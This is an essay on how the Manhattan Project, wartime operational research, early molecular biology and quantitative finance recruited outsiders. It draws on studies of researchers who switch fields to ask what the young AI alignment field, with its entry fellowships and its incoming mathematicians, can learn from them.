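# How urgent research programs put outsiders to work, and what AI alignment can learn from them

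## The four programs and the alignment field in outline

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. The field is young, and many people who enter it trained for something else. Between the late 1930s and the 1980s, four other programs also drew people from unrelated disciplines and got results from them within a few years: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; wartime operational research (OR), the scientific study of military operations in progress; early molecular biology; and quantitative finance.

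An outsider is someone whose training and research record are in a different discipline from the problem they take up. An insider trained or already works in the field the outsider joins. Outsiders become insiders over time. Max Delbrück was a theoretical physicist when he took up viruses in the late 1930s, and by 1945 he was teaching the course through which others entered the subject.

Outsiders bring different things to a new field. Some apply the content of their old discipline to a new problem. A physicist pricing a stock option (the right to buy or sell a share later at a price fixed now) can turn the problem into the equation for heat spreading along a metal bar and solve it with a technique they already know. Others bring only the general habits of research. Cecil Gordon, a geneticist, studied how the Royal Air Force scheduled aircraft maintenance and got substantially more flying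 hours a month with no extra maintenance staff. According to the National Research Council's 1951 committee report *Operations Research*, none of the work drew on principles specific to genetics. Still others are specialists who supply one missing skill. George Kistiakowsky, a physical chemist, joined the bomb project because he knew explosives, and the designers needed charges that would squeeze a ball of plutonium evenly from every side.

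Gordon's and Kistiakowsky's successes offer different lessons to anyone who wants to copy them. Gordon's suggests that a good scientist can be useful wherever an organisation repeats the same task often enough to produce data. Kistiakowsky's supports the much narrower policy of finding out what a project lacks and hiring for that. The committee also cited a theoretical astronomer who had measured how well a department store's newspaper advertisements worked, and it took such cases as proof of the "transfer value" of scientific training. But the committee included veterans of the wartime groups and was writing partly to interest executives in the field, so the successes it chose don't show how often such moves fail.

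### The four programs

**Los Alamos.** Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in Germany in December 1938. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard warned President Roosevelt in August 1939, but American work then stalled. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes three years under a badly run, poorly resourced committee whose head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to the scientists. The government spent about $15 million in the three years before it fully committed and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

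Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapons, opened in 1943 under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. It was the project's scientific centre, but historian Alex Wellerstein's *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* (Federation of American Scientists, 2013) puts its share of spending at only 4 percent. The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the uranium and plutonium, took about 80 percent. At its peak the whole project employed nearly one American in a thousand, most of whom did not know what they were helping to make. The federal government paid, at first from discretionary funds that kept the project from Congress. The army set the problem, and success meant a working bomb before the war ended. The nuclear physicists at Los Alamos were nearly insiders, since fission was their subject. The chemists, metallurgists, mathematicians and explosives experts who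 worked beside them were more clearly outsiders.

**Operational research.** British scientists began operational research with radar. *The Origins of OR*, a guide from INFORMS, the field's professional society, explains that the term first covered research on fitting radar into Royal Air Force tactics, and by 1941 it had widened to planning all kinds of combat operations. The physicist Patrick Blackett led a group deliberately drawn from different fields at Anti-Aircraft Command, then formed others at Coastal Command and the Admiralty. In the United States, another physicist, Philip Morse, led the navy's group. Biologists and mathematicians joined the physicists. Governments funded the work, and commanders supplied the problems.

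The groups were small. About half a dozen scientists served at Fighter Command, and the British scientist Charles Goodeve credited them with doubling the effectiveness of an air defence that radar had already improved tenfold. The National Research Council reports that a brief study of the depth at which aircraft bombs should explode led to a fivefold gain against submarines. In the Bay of Biscay, patrols that the scientists had helped design sighted practically every submarine going in or out. Crews attacked about half of those they sighted and sank roughly a quarter of those they attacked. These are the participants' own figures, and historians have since disputed how much credit the scientists deserve. Much of the mathematics was elementary. According to INFORMS, the typical job was to gather data and run basic statistics, and the sophisticated methods that students now associate with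 the field mostly came after the war.

**Molecular biology**'s formative period ran from the late 1930s to the early 1960s, from Delbrück's first experiments on phage (viruses that infect bacteria) to the first readings of the genetic code. Delbrück's circle had picked its own question. The group wanted to know what a gene is, and how a single phage particle can infect a bacterium and produce some 200 particles half an hour later. For years, very few people were involved. The first phage meeting, in 1947, attracted eight people, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993), part of a memoir of Delbrück. The annual summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, on Long Island, taught well over 400 students, but this took 26 years.

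Nobody had commissioned this work, though the Rockefeller Foundation and the Carnegie Institution of Washington supported parts of it in America. In Britain, the Medical Research Council paid for the Cambridge unit where Francis Crick, a former physicist, and James Watson, who had trained in the phage group, worked out the structure of DNA in 1953. Newcomers from physics and chemistry joined biologists, bacteriologists and people with medical training. Success meant finding an explanation of heredity that held up when other scientists tested it.

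**Quantitative finance.** Financial firms began hiring scientists in noticeable numbers in the late 1970s. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published a formula for pricing options in 1973, the year an options exchange opened in Chicago. Banks then wanted people who could extend such formulas to new contracts and program them into a computer. They hired particle physicists, mathematicians and engineers, who became known as quants. Jim Simons, a mathematician, left his university for trading in 1978 and later staffed his firm, Renaissance Technologies, largely with scientists who had no background in finance.

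There is no census of the early quants, because the firms had no reason to publish one. A bank might start with a handful. The firms paid them out of trading revenue, the trading desks set the problems, and a model succeeded if it made money or prevented a loss. That test is quick, but a wrong model can be profitable for years, a flaw the other programs did not share to the same degree.

### The alignment field

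The number of alignment researchers depends mostly on whom one counts. The newest full headcount dates from September 2025. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety, which includes alignment and some neighbouring work, and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. The author listed organisations, looked at team pages, LinkedIn and published output, and made a self-described intuitive guess for each organisation. The technical total has grown by about 21 percent a year. If that rate held, the method would give roughly 770 people by December 2026.

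Readers of the analysis thought the figure was too low. One said Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table lists 30. Another noticed that the estimates for past years rose with each revision, and inferred that the current count might be 50 to 100 percent too low. The author replied that the past estimates had risen partly because the model changed, and it now assumes every organisation has always been its present size. This weakens the inference but doesn't rule it out. A defensible guess for the end of 2026 seems to be between 800 and 1,500 technical specialists.

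Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on who is included. Arb Research, which publishes an annual review of technical AI safety, estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on a single approach, adjusting a finished model's behaviour by training on its outputs. Most of them work in product teams at AI companies, and a stricter count leaves them out. Publications have grown much faster than headcounts. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found 34 AI safety papers at the conferences it studied in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. A workforce growing by a fifth each year could hardly have written all of those. Many of the authors are probably machine-learning researchers who write on safety some of the time, or whose usual subject now carries the label. The companies still employ few safety specialists, who "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", according to a rough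 staffing estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026).

The alignment field's thousand people are far fewer than the Manhattan Project employed, but far more than the eight who came to Delbrück's meeting. Going by the historical record, we can infer little about the field's chances from its size.

Money for alignment research comes from AI companies, governments and philanthropy. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In 2026 it gave $50 million for two years of work to Kairos, an organisation founded in 2024 to bring people into AI safety. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen to such funding if AI companies lost most of their value. Donors include the OpenAI Foundation and employees of frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models), and Chen suspects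 that other big donors are also heavily invested in AI. The nearest historical parallel is in finance, where the quants who built risk models for traders were paid from those traders' profits.

Nobody defines the problem for the whole alignment field. Arb Research catalogues dozens of research agendas, some with contradictory premises. People who train models toward better behaviour tend to assume that a model will not easily learn to deceive its trainers. Researchers in AI control assume for planning purposes that the model is already working against them, and design safeguards that would hold even then. Both groups can be doing useful work, but they will give a newcomer different answers about what the field needs to solve.

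In practice, most newcomers get their first problem from a mentor in an entry program: a course, fellowship or residency built to bring people into alignment research. Garg, in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), collected the projects and mentor streams that four of these programs advertise and treats each one as a bet by senior researchers on what will matter. The main programs include the following, with terms from cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026):

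- **MATS** (Berkeley and London): twelve weeks of full-time research under a mentor, with a possible extension of six to twelve months. It pays $1,250 a week and adds a budget for computing.
- **LASR Labs** (London): thirteen weeks in which small teams take a project through to publication, with a £15,000 stipend.
- **ERA** (Cambridge): a ten-week fellowship in AI safety and governance, open to people at any career stage.
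- **ARENA** (London): a technical bootcamp of four to five weeks for engineers, free to those it admits.
- **Astra** (Berkeley): five months at $8,400 a month, with no requirement of earlier AI safety experience.

SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp, which Garg also surveyed, offer further mentored projects. MATS is the largest of the research programs. It places around 120 fellows with around 100 mentors in each cohort, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) puts its total since 2021 at several hundred scholars. Many entrants to such programs are outsiders only in a weak sense. ARENA expects its engineers to already know Python, linear algebra, calculus and probability, and someone who already trains neural networks has much less to learn than Delbrück did when he moved from quantum theory to bacteria.

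### How urgent, and for whom

People who want a problem solved quickly often call for "a Manhattan Project". Wellerstein set up an alert for the phrase and found that someone wanted one almost every week. The subjects included cancer, solar power, nutritional supplements, and protecting Manhattan from the rising sea. The phrase is rare in Google's corpus of digitised books during the Cold War and becomes more common only after the Soviet Union fell. Most people who use it mean a big government investment in science. The original was a secret military and industrial project that cost five times its first estimate, and its purpose shifted from deterring a German bomb to using an American one on Japan. Wellerstein would reserve the comparison for threats as serious as a Nazi atomic bomb.

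Some alignment researchers think they face a threat of that size. Even if they are right, the analogy does not extend to how the money was spent. By Ord's figures, about 60 percent of it went on separating one isotope of uranium from another, a task that physicists could specify well before anyone could do it at scale. Alignment has no equivalent production task, because its researchers still disagree about what they would need to produce. Ord, who wrote his history with technologies such as AI in mind, recommends reading it as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land."

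The cases also differ in urgency. Los Alamos and the OR groups worked under the pressure of war, although the American bomb effort shows that war alone does not make a government hurry. Quants had to keep up with a market that opened every morning. The phage workers had rivals and their own excitement but no deadline, yet they transformed biology in about twenty years. Alignment researchers have a deadline, because they want their methods ready before AI systems become too capable to correct. AI companies largely determine when that will be, and forecasts of the date differ by decades.

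| Field | Clock | Client | Agreed goal | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, 1943–45 | War; fear of a German bomb | US Army | A usable atomic bomb | It explodes |
| Operational research, to 1945 | War, week by week | Military commanders | More effect from existing forces | Field data before and after a change |
| Molecular biology, late 1930s to early 1960s | None | None | A physical account of the gene | Experiments that others can repeat |
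| Quantitative finance, from the late 1970s | The trading day | Trading desks | Prices and hedges that make money | Profit and loss |
| AI alignment, 2026 | Progress in AI; end date unknown | Labs, governments and donors, with no single one in charge | Broad aim shared, specific problems disputed | None agreed; papers, hires and model evaluations stand in |

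## What studies of field-switching say about outsiders

The four programs are famous because outsiders did well in them. Over the past fifteen years or so, economists and others have found that when researchers change subject under ordinary conditions, their work suffers on average.

### The cost of moving

The largest of these studies is *The pivot penalty in research*, which Hill and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. It covers about 26 million papers, as well as patents. They scored each paper by comparing the journals it cites with those its author had cited before. The score runs from zero, for the same journals in the same proportions, to one, for entirely new journals. About 7 percent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were among the most-cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with about 2 percent of the most distant papers. Hill and colleagues call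 this fall in impact the pivot penalty. It appears in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over five decades.

People might change subject because their old work was going badly, which would produce the same pattern. Hill and colleagues therefore studied moves prompted by outside events. When a journal retracts a paper, scientists who had built on it may have to change subject, and those who moved further still suffered the penalty. The COVID-19 pandemic, the nearest recent equivalent to an urgent research program, drew scientists from many fields to one problem within months. Demand for the subject gave COVID papers more impact than other papers on average, but the COVID papers by researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work did worst.

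Citations record how other scientists receive a paper, which is only a rough guide to its worth. An anonymous referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the paper under-explored the benefits of pivoting. The referee suggested that delayed rewards or changing journal preferences might explain part of the result, and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields. The measure also describes individual papers, so it mostly captures a newcomer's first steps. Delbrück's first phage paper, for example, was an enormous pivot, but by his tenth he was hardly pivoting at all.

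*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programs who switch disciplines face a penalty in admissions similar to the one established scientists face when they move. Established scientists leave behind a reputation and a network, but applicants have little of either to lose, so that loss may not explain the penalty. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty, although the evidence for this is only suggestive. Students who switched and enrolled were less likely than others to graduate and no more likely to write exceptional papers. This is discouraging because admissions committees had apparently held them to a higher standard than other applicants.

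*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) followed scientists whose funding suffered from geopolitical tensions. Those who changed topic had lower citation impact but lost less of their American funding than those who stayed close to their old work.

If switching topics is difficult, scientists should want compensation for it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much compensation they would need, using grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The agency sometimes requests applications on a topic it has chosen, and Myers compared 453 of these requests, from 2006 to 2009, with the earlier papers of the scientists who might have applied. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, similarity to a scientist's past work influenced who applied much more than the amount of money on offer did.

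The best-known figure from this work comes from the abstract of an early draft, which Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduced. According to that abstract, getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", takes four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract mentions only a substantial amount, so the $1 million is best read as an order of magnitude. Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, perhaps by enough to cover the extra cost. All of them were biomedical researchers choosing between grants, and the price might be very different for someone who believes a war depends on the research.

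### Where outsiders did better

Prize contests produced the opposite pattern. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems and offer cash, typically around $25,000, for a solution. The company's own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of the problems. Anyone may enter, and the company judges the answers without knowing who sent them. Entrants solved 49 of 166 problems.

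The authors asked people who had submitted solutions to rate, from 1 to 7, how far the problem was from their own expertise. Each additional point of distance raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent. This appears to mean percentage points, which would be a sizeable effect, since 12 percent of the sample had won. Women also won more often than men, which the authors link to women's marginal position in science. But the sample included only seven winning women, and women may have entered only when they were unusually sure of their answers.

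One company's laboratory could not work out the toxicological significance of a pathology it had observed, even after consulting specialists. A protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods that were common in her field. Her case seems typical, since nearly three quarters of the winners relied at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. They are more like the physicist who prices an option with the heat equation than like Gordon, who took only his general research habits to the Royal Air Force.

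The finding about distance is fragile. It depends on 320 complete replies, only 39 of them from winners, and it was no longer statistically significant when Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams. Most entrants also weren't very far from their own fields. The average distance was 2.9, where 1 meant inside the entrant's field and 4 meant at its boundary. Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that the benefit would reverse at greater distances, because people who thought a problem was far too remote from their field would never have entered.

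Established fields rarely invite outsiders in like this. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines what happens when a field loses its leading figure. The study covers 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It uses the topics of the scientists' last papers to define 3,076 narrow subfields, and compares these with about 31,000 matched subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

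Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died, the output of the star's former collaborators in the subfield fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison group, while everyone else's rose by 8.6 percent. The increase was largest among highly cited papers. They estimate that non-collaborators produced about 38 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations, but the number in the bottom quarter hardly changed. The additional papers were more likely to come from scientists who had not previously been active in the star's field. These newcomers worked on the subfield's central topics but drew on literature from outside it.

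Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge star scientists who were still alive. "Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" concludes that the stars probably hadn't used their control of grants or journals to keep outsiders away. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

An "outsider" in this study may have come from a closely related field, though. The average subfield contained fewer than 80 papers, so someone could enter it from elsewhere in biomedicine without making what Hill and colleagues would count as a large pivot. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying the result to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics or high-energy physics.

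### Sudden inflows

In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish academics. Refugee physicists later formed the core of the Manhattan Project, but their contribution is hard to measure because much of their work was secret and few of them patented it. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, studied chemists instead. They compared patenting by American inventors between 60 technology classes where émigré chemists held patents and 106 classes where only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' classes relative to the others.

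The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow anyway, or been shut out of them. To avoid bias from either, a second estimate used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have been choosing with America in mind. It gave an increase of 71 percent.

The increase came from Americans who entered these fields, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 classes before, and not from existing inventors becoming more productive. The émigrés were experienced chemists who continued to work in chemistry after changing country. The case is at most a model for bringing in a few experts whom newcomers can follow.

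Moser and colleagues' evidence comes from a small group of 26 émigré chemists, only 13 of whom held US patents. Their estimate also fell noticeably when they allowed for patenting trends that had begun before the émigrés arrived.

Soviet mathematicians had a different effect on American mathematics. More than 1,000 of them emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, many to the United States. Decades of isolation had given the two countries different specialities. For every American paper, Soviet mathematicians had published 1.4 in integral equations but only 0.06 in statistics. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) therefore compares Americans who suddenly faced many new colleagues with Americans who faced few.

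American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with Soviet mathematics became less productive. They were less likely to write an outstanding paper, and more likely to move to a weaker institution or stop publishing. The émigrés' own papers roughly made up for the loss, but the study found no evidence that total output had grown much. The proposed explanation is that universities had a limited number of posts, and journals a limited number of pages. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same institutions, but students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-style fields lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

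When journal space is scarce, counting papers can't show whether the mathematics improved. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician then at Harvard, told the *New York Times* in 1990 that the Soviet visits had been "fantastic". He may have been right about the ideas, even though careers suffered.

The chemists' fields could expand because the patent office had no quota on patents. The wartime laboratories could expand too, and had little trouble with crowding. Crowding could become a problem in alignment if entry programs train people faster than organisations create posts and find supervisors for them.

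### Averages and best attempts

The pivot penalty is an average over everyone who changes fields, but a company that posts a problem on InnoCentive needs only one good answer and can ignore the rest. Outsiders can therefore be the better group to ask even if their answers are worse on average.

Suppose each attempt at a problem gets a quality score, and it takes a score of at least 80 to solve the problem. Insiders average 50 and outsiders 40, but outsiders' scores vary twice as much. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, the chances that an attempt succeeds are as follows.

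| | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 50 | 10 | 0.13% | 13% |
| Outsiders | 40 | 20 | 2.3% | 90% |

An insider competing against one outsider gets the higher score about two times in three. But 100 outsiders will probably solve the problem, while 100 insiders probably won't.

Around 98 of those 100 outsiders still fail, so someone has to be able to pick out the ones who succeeded. InnoCentive's clients stated in advance what a solution had to achieve, and received about ten submissions per problem. When each attempt takes a year to check, or when nobody can agree which attempt worked, an organisation does better with the group with the higher average.

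These numbers are too favorable to outsiders. With so wide a spread, outsiders would write more than their share of highly cited papers, but Hill and colleagues found that they write fewer. An average of 35 and a standard deviation of 15 for outsiders would fit that result better. About 7 percent of insiders and 2 percent of outsiders would then score above 65. Outsiders would match insiders only at 80, a score that about one attempt in 740 reaches in either group, so a contest with ten entries would gain nothing from the outsiders' wider spread.

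So outsiders probably did well on InnoCentive mainly for reasons other than the wider spread. The companies' own specialists had usually tried first, so the field's standard methods had already failed. And of the roughly 240 people who read the full description of a typical problem, ten chose to submit an answer, presumably because they recognised something they knew how to do. A research program can look for that kind of fit when it recruits, as Los Alamos did with Kistiakowsky. It can also keep people long enough to learn the new subject well.

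### The programs nobody remembers

These studies include failures. InnoCentive's records include the 117 problems that nobody solved, and the pivot penalty data include millions of papers that few people cited. People remember the four historical programs because they succeeded, and there is no list of the programs that recruited clever outsiders and got nothing, so we can't calculate how often such programs succeed. We know of some failures or partial failures, such as econophysics, in which physicists took up economics with much less effect on the field, but most have probably left little trace.

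Finding a practice in every famous case is weak evidence that it works, because programs that failed may have used it too. Suppose 40 programs all recruited physicists, taught them a short course and gave them mentors. If four succeeded because their problems happened to be ready to be solved, those practices would be common to all four successes even though the other 36 programs used them and failed.

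The same bias affects accounts of individuals. Histories of molecular biology contain much more about Delbrück and Crick than about most of the people who took the Cold Spring Harbor course.

Comparisons within a program are more informative. For example, a military command might have adopted one recommendation from its scientists and ignored another, or a laboratory might have changed how it organised its newcomers halfway through. Records of outsiders who failed inside a successful program also help, because the program's success can't explain their failure.

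## Why people left their own fields, and who reached them

Most scientists prefer to stay close to the work they know, so a program that wants outsiders has to find people with a reason to move. Some have lost their prospects in their own field. Others want something the new field offers, such as an interesting question, a salary or a chance to help win a war. Either way, somebody usually has to tell them that the work exists and that they could do it. The four programs differed greatly in how much their recruitment depended on poor prospects elsewhere, the appeal of the new work and personal contact.

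### Closed doors

American physicists had little trouble finding work in the 1960s. A new PhD could expect a government job in an area such as radar, or one of many permanent university posts. *The great escape to Wall Street*, Physics World's review of Emanuel Derman's memoir *My Life as a Quant* (2004), describes how this changed in the 1970s, when oil prices and inflation rose, the government cut its support for science, and many physicists had to look for work elsewhere.

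Derman was one of them. He spent seven years on a doctorate in particle physics at Columbia University and then took a series of short research posts. His wife and child lived in Manhattan while he held one of these posts in Colorado, and he spent much of his time there alone wondering whether to give up physics. He then worked for five years at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, where he solved business problems and disliked the hierarchy. He was almost 40 when he joined the bank Goldman Sachs in November 1985.

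Physics had turned people away for years before banks wanted many of them. A shortage of jobs pushes scientists out of their field, but where they go depends on who is hiring. The programming Derman learned during his detour at Bell Labs proved essential to his later career. According to Physics World, his biggest improvement to the first pricing model he worked on at Goldman was a user-friendly interface.

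Physicists had another shock on 19 October 1993, when the House of Representatives voted 264 to 159 to stop funding the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC), a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas. The project had already cost $2 billion, and the estimate for the whole machine had risen from $4.4 billion to $11 billion. In *The legacy of the Superconducting Super Collider*, Blyth (2013) recalls that two of his Harvard roommates, both doctoral students in theoretical physics, saw the academic job market collapsing and went to a large investment bank in New York. They told him that derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) seemed mathematically challenging. He left his academic career and followed them to Wall Street.

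Blyth calls the scientists who moved into finance in the early 1990s the "SSC generation". He concedes that a direct link between the cancellation of the SSC and the growth of quantitative finance is hard to prove, and there are good reasons to doubt a strong one. Banks had been hiring physicists for over a decade by then. Blyth himself was a statistician, whose job prospects depended little on an accelerator, and he moved because friends recommended the work. The cancellation probably increased the number of scientists going into finance, but the movement had already begun.

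In wartime Britain, security rules barred Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, physicists who had left Austria and Germany, from radar work because of their origins. Both were at the University of Birmingham, where colleagues were developing a secret radar transmitter. The authorities did not think uranium important enough to restrict in the same way. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls worked out how much of the rare isotope uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction. Earlier estimates for ordinary uranium had run to tons. Theirs was about a pound, which was much too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry such a bomb. The British government set up a committee to follow up their memorandum, and that committee wrote the British report that stalled in America.

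Exclusion from radar gave Frisch and Peierls time to do this while British physicists of similar ability were busy with other work. They already had the ability, since Frisch had helped to explain fission and Peierls had published a method for calculating a critical mass in 1939.

Many of the refugees who later worked at Los Alamos had faced discrimination in both Europe and America. Gibson (2022), in *Looks can be deceiving*, an article in the laboratory's own magazine, quotes the physicist Jack Shlachter, who has studied the Jewish scientists there. He says that at least half of the laboratory's Jewish physicists had come to America because of persecution, and that some American universities and companies then turned them away under quotas. Los Alamos hired them. By May 1945, Jews made up about two thirds of the leadership of its Theoretical Division. The historians Gibson interviewed say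 that the project's leaders wanted the best people they could get and never set out to assemble a diverse staff. Some of those people were easier to recruit because other employers had discriminated against them.

Radar also created a shortage of physicists, which affected who joined operational research. When Patrick Blackett formed his group at Anti-Aircraft Command in 1940, he could see that radar would take the available physicists, so he picked biologists and physiologists from the universities. One was Andrew Huxley, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on nerve impulses. People often credit the group's mixture of fields for its success, but Blackett seems to have mixed them at least partly because physicists were scarce, and he may well have come to value the mixture later. Nobody can say how an all-physicist group would have done, because there weren't enough physicists to form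 one.

### A question, and money to work on it

Molecular biology could offer newcomers few jobs in its early years, so it relied heavily on its question to attract them. The best-known statement of that question is *What Is Life?* (1944), a short book that Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, based on his public lectures in Dublin.

Schrödinger began with a puzzle that any physicist could follow. Many physical laws look exact only because they average over huge numbers of atoms. If *n* particles take part in a process, random motion disturbs the average by a fraction of roughly 1/√*n*. For a million particles this is a tenth of a percent, and for a thousand about 3 percent. Schrödinger estimated from experiments on mutations caused by X-rays that a gene might contain only about a thousand atoms. Yet families pass on traits unchanged for centuries, and his example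 was the protruding lower lip in portraits of the Habsburgs.

Averaging could not explain why so small an object was so stable. Schrödinger proposed that a gene must be a molecule whose atoms are held in place by quantum forces, so that it changes only when it receives enough energy to shift into a different stable arrangement. He called it an "aperiodic crystal", a solid whose pattern does not repeat, and suggested that such a pattern could carry a code. He took much of this from a model that Max Delbrück had published with two colleagues in 1935. He also thought that studying living matter might reveal new laws of physics, and many physicists found this the most exciting part.

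Francis Crick, James Watson and Maurice Wilkins, who shared a Nobel Prize for their work on DNA, all said Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* had influenced them. Crick had spent the war designing naval mines. Wilkins had worked on separating uranium isotopes for the Manhattan Project and wanted a subject that had nothing to do with weapons. But the book can't have recruited Delbrück, who had turned to biology a decade earlier. The evidence of its influence is also skewed, because interviewers have asked famous scientists about their reading far more often than they have asked others. Max Perutz, who ran the Cambridge unit where Watson and Crick worked, later judged that what was true in the book wasn't original and that most of what was original wasn't true. Schrödinger recruited physicists partly with the promise of new laws of physics, and although none turned up, the physicists did well in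 biology.

They also needed somebody to pay them. From 1932 the mathematician Warren Weaver directed the Rockefeller Foundation's grants in natural science, and he steered them toward applying physical and chemical methods to biology. He was calling the subject "molecular biology" by 1938. In 1937 the foundation gave Delbrück a fellowship to study genetics at the California Institute of Technology, which let him pursue an interest in biology that began when he heard the physicist Niels Bohr lecture on it in 1932. He also had a practical reason to leave Germany, where Nazi officials had judged him politically unfit for a university teaching post.

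Banks could pay far more than universities, and Blyth says the money "certainly" helped make quant careers popular. He also mentions the dynamism of the work, and the attraction for his roommates seems to have been partly intellectual. Few of these people can have known exactly how much each motive mattered, and most of the evidence is what they wrote or said years later.

### What Oppenheimer could say

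Robert Oppenheimer began recruiting for Los Alamos at the end of 1942, when many of the best American physicists already had war work. He travelled around the country talking to people working on radar, underwater sound and the existing uranium projects. He had to ask them to live on an army post in the New Mexico desert until the war ended, with limits on their families' travel.

Secrecy made recruiting harder. In February 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, and James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, wrote Oppenheimer a letter about how the laboratory would work, which he was allowed to show to candidates. It described the product as "an instrument of war" and gave a code name. Nuclear physicists could guess what the product was, but other candidates had to rely on Oppenheimer's word that the job was important. Oppenheimer recalled in 1954 that the idea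 of disappearing into the desert had disturbed many scientists, but that almost everyone realised the work might decide the war and would be part of history.

Oppenheimer also dealt with individual objections. The army planned to put the scientists in uniform, and several refused. Robert Bacher, who came from the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in his acceptance letter that it would also be his resignation on the day the laboratory became military. The army dropped the plan. Richard Feynman's wife had tuberculosis, so Oppenheimer found her a sanatorium in Albuquerque and telephoned Feynman to tell him. Isidor Rabi, another physicist working on radar, refused to move but agreed to advise.

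George Kistiakowsky, the explosives expert, was reluctant for a different reason. He wanted to help win the war and doubted the bomb would be ready in time. Pressure from Conant, whom he knew from the Harvard chemistry department, did most to change his mind. These scientists already had useful jobs, and most of them already believed the war mattered. They needed someone whose scientific judgment they trusted to tell them this project was a better use of their time.

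### Mathematicians in 2026

AI's progress in mathematics is now giving mathematicians a reason to leave the field. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about arrangements of points in the plane, and more results followed within weeks. In early August about 40 mathematicians met at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco to discuss what their profession would do next. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work taken* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk there called "The End of Mathematics", about a future in which AI produces so much research that nobody has a reason to employ human experts. He considers this unlikely but wants mathematicians to prepare. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who helped to organise the meeting, said mathematicians might instead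 work like museum curators, choosing among AI's discoveries, or turn to AI safety.

Jacob Tsimerman, another of the organisers, had already made that choice. In July he received the Fields Medal, mathematics' most prestigious prize, for work that included helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which links arithmetic and geometry. Within hours he announced that he would join OpenAI to work on AI safety. He expects AI to do mathematics better than mathematicians within two years, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), and he has stopped taking graduate students because the careers they are training for may not exist. AI systems' work in mathematics since July has not made his forecast look too bold.

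Tsimerman has always liked to solve hard problems before anyone else does, and he doubts that mathematics will mean as much to him once machines are better at it. But he seems to have worried about AI before he worried about his profession. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) notes that in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on "omnicidal" futures, in which AI kills most or all of humanity. AI systems were then only beginning to do well at high-school competition problems. He regards AI safety as the most important question of our time and thinks an AI company is the best place for him to work on it. He wants mathematicians to study how groups of AI agents behave and to prove that such systems won't act in unintended ways.

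While a student at Princeton, Tsimerman spent two months as an intern at Jane Street, a quantitative trading firm, and worked part-time for another investment firm. He liked the hard problems and clever colleagues but went back to mathematics, where a good academic career was open to him, because he preferred longer and freer projects. He is still somewhat cautious about leaving. According to the notes to his interview with the podcast TOE, his departure from academia is temporary, and he is grieving over it.

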